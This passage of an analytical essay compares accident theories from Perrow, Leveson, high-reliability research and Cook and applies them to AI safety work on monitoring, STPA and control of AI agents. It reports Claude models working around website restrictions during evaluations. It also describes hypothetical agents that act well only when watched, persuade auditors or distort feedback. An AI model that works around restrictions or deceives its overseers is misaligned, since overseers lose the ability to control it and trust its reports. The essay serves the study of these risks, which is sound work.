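Another piece of advice is that everyone in the organization should agree on the importance of safety. Dulac and colleagues reply that this is easy on an aircraft carrier in peacetime, when flights can wait, but most organizations exist for some purpose other than safety. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to the launch of a space station module, while its managers maintained that safety came first. Dulac and colleagues suggest that an outside body could enforce safety standards, so that schedule and budget pressures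 cannot weaken them.

Leveson also accuses high-reliability researchers of confusing reliability with safety. A reliable component does what its specification requires. A gun that always fires is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded mall, but it is safe to fire only in the desert. The operators at Three Mile Island were reliable in this sense because they followed their training, yet their actions were not safe. An operator can also act safely by being unreliable, as when breaking a bad rule prevents an accident.

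This dispute is partly about the name "high reliability". Dekker and colleagues agree that safety is not the same as reliability, and say the label came to fit the research less and less well. The researchers had expected people in these organizations to think of safety as avoiding errors, but found that they thought of it more as a belief that they could go on working safely, which they kept up by constantly preparing for surprises.

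Dekker and colleagues present resilience engineering as a way to put high-reliability research into practice. Researchers in both traditions treat safety as something an organization does, warn against taking past success as a guarantee of future safety, and want people with different backgrounds to challenge the usual view of the risks. Dekker and colleagues also want someone to have the authority and resources to say no when production pressure is high, a proposal similar to the outside standards that Leveson's group suggests.

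Leveson is harsher about high-reliability principles in practice, saying that organizations that followed them "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years. She cites the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But she does not compare these organizations with similar ones that ignored the principles, so the examples are weak evidence against the principles.

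### Three engines without oil

In May 1983 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 flying from Miami to Nassau lost oil pressure in all three engines. Two stopped, and the third failed at about the time the crew landed safely. Dulac and colleagues date the incident to 1984, the year of the official report.

Woods and colleagues explain that two mechanics had replaced the master chip detector in each engine the night before. This part reveals engine wear and needs a rubber seal, or O-ring, to keep the oil in. The mechanics normally took detectors from their foreman's cabinet with the seals already fitted. That night the cabinet was empty, so they went to the stockroom, where the detectors came without seals. They worked by feel in poor light and did not notice that the seals were missing. Then they ran the engines to check for leaks, but not for long enough, because their work card did not say how long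 to run them.

Broadly in line with Cook's treatise, Woods and colleagues interpret the incident as a set of latent failures that did no harm until the cabinet was empty. The mechanics' routine had also been a sensible adaptation, since it saved them the work of fitting seals when someone else had already done it.

The accident fits Perrow's categories less neatly. He would probably call it a component failure accident, because the damage followed a path that engineers could have expected, from a missing seal to a leak to a failed engine. But the pilots could not believe that three engines had failed separately and suspected the electrical system, and such confusion is typical of a system accident.

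Dulac and colleagues cite the incident to argue against high-reliability researchers' trust in redundancy, because having three engines is little protection if mechanics make the same mistake on all of them. A high-reliability researcher could reply that the airline had failed to learn from its small failures. Eight earlier incidents had involved defective seals or badly installed detectors, and the Federal Aviation Administration had blamed individual mechanics. The airline also reasoned that its procedures must be sound because other airlines used essentially the same ones without this problem.

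An analyst using STAMP would probably begin with the constraint that no aircraft may fly with an unsealed detector. The mechanics' model was wrong because they believed detectors came with seals, and the leak check gave them false feedback. The stockroom could therefore pack a seal with every detector, the work card could state how long to run the engines, and designers could make a detector that does not fit without its seal. But the analyst would have to find out how the mechanics worked on an ordinary night. The work cards would not show this, because the mechanics had initialled the step for fitting new seals every time.

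## What AI safety writers take from each account

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Since at least 2019, writers on the subject have borrowed from accident research, at first mostly for warnings and general principles. More recently, some have used Leveson's method STPA to look for hazards in how AI companies use their own models.

### Perrow's two dimensions

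Williams and Yampolskiy turned Perrow's ideas into a checklist for judging an AI system before it fails in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). An analyst lists the things the AI can affect, scores the coupling and complexity around each one, and combines the scores to roughly estimate the risk of a system accident. The analyst also notes how quickly the AI's outputs take effect, how well people can see what is happening, how much attention they pay and how easily they can correct a fault. To estimate the worst possible damage, the analyst imagines that a hostile person has taken control of the AI.

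Williams and Yampolskiy give as one example Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users manipulated into producing hate speech. They rate its coupling and complexity as high, and recommend that a person check every tweet before it goes out. That would probably have kept the hate speech off Twitter, but it would also have sacrificed much of the speed that makes a chatbot worth having. Perrow and Leveson both expect safer designs to involve this kind of trade-off.

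Williams and Yampolskiy also apply Perrow's warning that safety devices can cause trouble. At Three Mile Island, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges confused the operators. A tool that explains an AI system's behaviour could also confuse operators, because a plausible but false explanation is harder to work with than a bare alarm. They still think such tools can be worth having if they are accurate enough or if operators know when to doubt them, which is closer to Cook's view of new defences than to Perrow's.

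Some AI safety writers try to reconcile Perrow with high-reliability research by following a 2009 paper by Shrivastava and colleagues. In a well-run organization, people's habits slowly drift away from written procedures, and the parts of the organization become less closely coordinated. High-reliability practices slow this drift. If it goes far enough, people are unprepared when an emergency demands close coordination, and the kind of accident Perrow described can follow. On this view, each theory is right about a different period in an organization's life. The compromise is sensible, but it gives managers no way to know which period they are in.

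Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) borrow more selectively in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to help researchers reduce existential risks (those that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects). They recommend loose coupling, citing Perrow, and also list redundancy and layered defences, but don't mention his argument that redundancy can cause accidents. They cite *Normal Accidents* to support the claim that such concepts have let dozens of industries run hazardous systems "without catastrophes", which is nearly the opposite of Perrow's conclusion.

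Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that nobody can reduce risk to zero, and propose counting "nines of reliability" instead. If an event has a probability *p* of going well, it has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes the average wait for one ten times longer, for example 10,000 years instead of 1,000 when the yearly risk falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. They conclude that people should keep adding nines, because even one existential catastrophe is intolerable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks inevitable accidents make safety work pointless. But there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the rate, and Leveson would add that a component can have many nines of reliability and still be unsafe.

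Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, agree with Perrow that failure is a normal behaviour of complex systems, but they reject the idea that disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal, Challenger and Three Mile Island were unforeseeable. They argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand and failed to act for organizational, political and economic reasons. Perrow would largely agree about the first three disasters, which he left out of his theory for similar reasons, but he would disagree about Three Mile Island.

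If the worst accidents come from interactions nobody can foresee, an AI company's main options are to simplify its systems or not build them. If they come from hazards that people know about and ignore, the company can look for familiar warning signs. Kroll and colleagues see several of these in the technology industry, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture in which nobody wants bad news. They recommend appointing senior safety staff, reviewing near misses honestly and welcoming "curmudgeons" who criticize everything. They think such measures can improve safety, but that the work is never finished.

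### Cook's smaller influence

Cook seems to have had much less direct influence on AI safety than Perrow or Leveson. At least three texts cite *How Complex Systems Fail*, but only two use it in an argument. The third, Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), lists it as further reading.

Williams and Yampolskiy cite Cook for the claim that complex systems are inherently hazardous. They also quote his line "People continuously create safety" to explain why operators must be able to see trouble coming and step in. That is only a small part of what Cook meant, since he was mostly describing ordinary work, long before there is an emergency. They add a worry Cook would have recognized, that operators pay less attention and lose skill as a system becomes more automated, so a driver who rarely drives may suddenly have to take over from a failing autopilot.

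Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Cook when they say it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed to a failure than to look for a root cause. They then apply this idea to deciding what safety research is worth doing, which Cook did not address. They argue that researchers should not have to show a direct chain from their work to a prevented catastrophe, because a better safety culture or cheaper safety features can also help.

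This is reasonable, but researchers could claim that almost any project helps indirectly. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly guard against that by asking them to measure whether their work improves an AI system's safety more than its general abilities.

### High reliability when the technology keeps changing

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich became interested in high-reliability organizations through a military accident. The USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with an automated defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The Navy then overhauled its training for Aegis crews and adopted many high-reliability practices.

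Dietterich argues in *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019) that people and AI systems should together form a high-reliability organization. The AI should watch for anomalies in its own behaviour, the people around it and its surroundings, and combine several different models so that an error in one is less likely to go unnoticed. He does not ask whether the practices he recommends caused the good records of the organizations that researchers studied.

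Dietterich's most useful advice is not to deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but they also had 2,451 false alarms, about 91% of the total. Dietterich thinks a police force could cope with this if staff checked every alarm carefully. But he rejects putting the same technology in officers' body cameras. Even if it were equally accurate there, it would be much more dangerous, because an officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time to check.

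Dietterich also wants AI systems to monitor the people they work with for signs such as complacency, and to have the power to halt operations, as even junior sailors do on an aircraft carrier. This makes most sense where stopping does little harm. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because its software responded to a false signal by shutting down the engines during descent.

High-reliability research is harder to apply to the companies that develop AI. The original field studies looked at organizations, such as aircraft carriers, that repeated the same tasks thousands of times with fairly stable, well-understood technology. An AI company can replace the model at the centre of its work overnight.

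Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, explain why this is dangerous. They studied a hypothetical company whose software engineers use an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks such as writing and running code largely by itself. The company tunes its monitoring to the agent's usual behaviour. When it upgrades the model, the agent's behaviour changes at once, but the monitoring may still be tuned to the old behaviour.

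Slow feedback is also a problem, since a flaw in a model may stay hidden for months, whereas a mistake on a flight deck usually shows quickly. AI companies can still reward people who report errors, and they can distrust the first explanation of an odd result. Letting the person who knows most decide will be harder when nobody understands the model very well.

### STPA inside an AI company

Leveson's distinction between a safe component and a safe system applies to AI. Developers often test a model by itself, for example to measure how often it refuses harmful requests. Kroll and colleagues think such tests are necessary but cannot establish that a system is safe. They describe a healthcare model that helped decide which patients should get extra care. Its developers used patients' past medical costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care than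 equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that this choice would cause it. As with Leveson's chemical reactor, the harm came from a bad specification, and a model that predicted costs more accurately would not have helped.

Roel Dobbe and others argued for using STPA in AI safety. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) later applied it to a company that uses an AI agent for research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The loss Mylius wanted to prevent was a leak of the company's secrets.

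Several of the possible causes he found were organizational. Security staff might shut the agent down too late because they lack the authority to overrule research managers, or because the company is in a hurry. The agent might talk the person checking its work into approving it. Tests of the model alone would be unlikely to reveal that the security staff can be overruled.

Mylius compared his results with an earlier sketch of a safety argument for the same situation, but that sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. He accepts that another systematic method might have found the same problems. So his study gives AI companies more reason to use some systematic method than to use STPA in particular.

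Mylius reports that Google tried STPA on the reliability of its services, using two engineers who worked part-time for five months. If Google had discovered the defects they found earlier, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius uses this example to answer companies that may object that STPA is slow and needs experts they do not have. He suggests that an AI company start with one threat and one or two analysts, and record the cost and any new hazards they find. Such a trial would be much more informative than more examples on paper.

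Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to a hypothetical company they reconstructed from public documents. They first checked whether companies' published safety plans state who is responsible for what, and found about 50 gaps. For example, the documents name someone who can expand the use of a model but nobody who can cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues stress that such a person may exist without the public knowing.

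AI safety writers who used STPA identified a different danger, that an order to stop the agent may come too late because the company takes too long to decide or the warning is waiting in a queue. This can happen even when the order is correct and the equipment works perfectly.

Their third method, FRAM, comes from Hollnagel, whose ideas Leveson attacked in *Safety-III*. An analyst using FRAM assumes that every control works as designed and asks how ordinary variation could still combine to cause an accident. Carlucci and colleagues found that FRAM complemented STPA well. In one of their scenarios, managers grant more and more exceptions to the rules, remove alarms that never seem to catch anything, and give reviewers more code without more time. Each change is sensible by itself, but together they weaken every safeguard. This closely resembles the marginal creep that Cook and Rasmussen described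 in hospitals.

In another scenario, people gradually come to judge the agent's new work against its own earlier code and tests. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests may come to reflect it. Reviewers also see the agent's explanation with the code, so even a careful reviewer may check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company's records, so they don't know whether any of this is happening. FRAM is supposed to describe work as people actually do it, and public documents can be as misleading as the work cards that the Eastern Airlines mechanics initialled. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want companies to report figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of exceptions to security rules, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Companies would give an auditor the sensitive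 details in confidence. These figures would help show how close a company is to the boundary of safe operation, a distance that Cook and Rasmussen could not measure in hospitals.

### Agents with goals of their own

The most serious objection to applying these theories to AI is that they were written to explain accidents. Perrow and Cook consider operators who make mistakes and machines that break, but not a part of the system that is trying to get past the safeguards. Some AI safety researchers fear that a capable AI system might do this because its goal conflicts with what its developers want. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to cut emissions only during tests. An AI system might likewise behave well only when it detects monitoring.

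This possibility weakens two of Cook's arguments. He thinks that catastrophe is rare partly because several latent failures must combine, and that the same combination is unlikely to happen twice. An agent looking for a way through the safeguards could find a combination that chance would almost never produce, and then use it again. Williams and Yampolskiy describe experiments in which Uesato and colleagues tested a machine learning system with disturbances chosen to make it fail, and found failures that random disturbances would have been extremely unlikely to reveal.

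Carlucci and colleagues concede that FRAM assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. STPA is better suited to agents that may not mean well because an analyst can ask how an agent might act unsafely whatever its intentions, as Mylius did when he considered an agent that persuades its auditor. But a controller in STAMP depends on accurate feedback, and an agent that can mislead its auditor can distort that feedback. Analysts then have to think like safety engineers and also like security engineers, who expect an intelligent opponent.

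Kroll and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They deny that AI is so new that safety has to be reinvented for it, and they reject the question of risk "from AI" because it distracts from the organizations that build and use AI. Their view has some merit, because even an agent with bad goals can do harm only if it has access to something valuable and its overseers fail to stop it, and companies can work on both with ordinary safety methods. Williams and Yampolskiy also found malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures, and thought the AI itself could be seen as malicious in only two of those.

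But that count is from 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, and past incidents are weak evidence about systems more capable than any that caused them. Kroll and colleagues' argument is strongest while people can still notice a problem and switch the system off. If an AI system could prevent this, a well-run organization might not be enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that people might be completely unable to recover from such a loss of control.

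An AI agent with no hostile goal can also complicate Cook's account. Cook treats people as the adaptable part of a system, making up for what its designers missed, but AI agents can now adapt too. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology behaves much the same way each time, because agents' behavior varies.

When a hospital's drug records were corrupted, a pharmacist worked around the computer, knowing that the purpose was to get the right drugs to patients. An AI agent may be just as good at working around an obstacle without recognizing that the obstacle was there to keep someone safe.

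### Claude on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

Applying the four accounts to this case takes some inference. Cook would probably recognize the workarounds as adaptation, though they removed a defence instead of making up for a missing one. He would also ask what pressures and earlier decisions had left the restrictions so easy to get around. Perrow might say that live internet access had coupled the tests to the outside world, so a mistake in a test could affect strangers before anyone noticed. Anthropic loosened that coupling by suspending access,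 which is the kind of redesign he recommends.

High-reliability researchers would approve of investigating and publishing incidents that did little damage, and would ask whether staff had seen earlier signs and felt free to report them. Leveson would start from a safety constraint, perhaps that a model under test must never act on a website outside the test, and ask why the controls had failed to enforce it. An instruction to the model is a weak control if the model can work around it. Cutting the model's connection to outside websites is much stronger because it does not depend on the model following instructions.

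Tests run under the suspension may reveal less about how a model behaves when it has internet access. The suspension also covers only evaluations, although some of the actions happened while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their own work. Agents often need the internet to be useful in that work, so Anthropic would have to accept less useful agents or find controls that work with the connection open.
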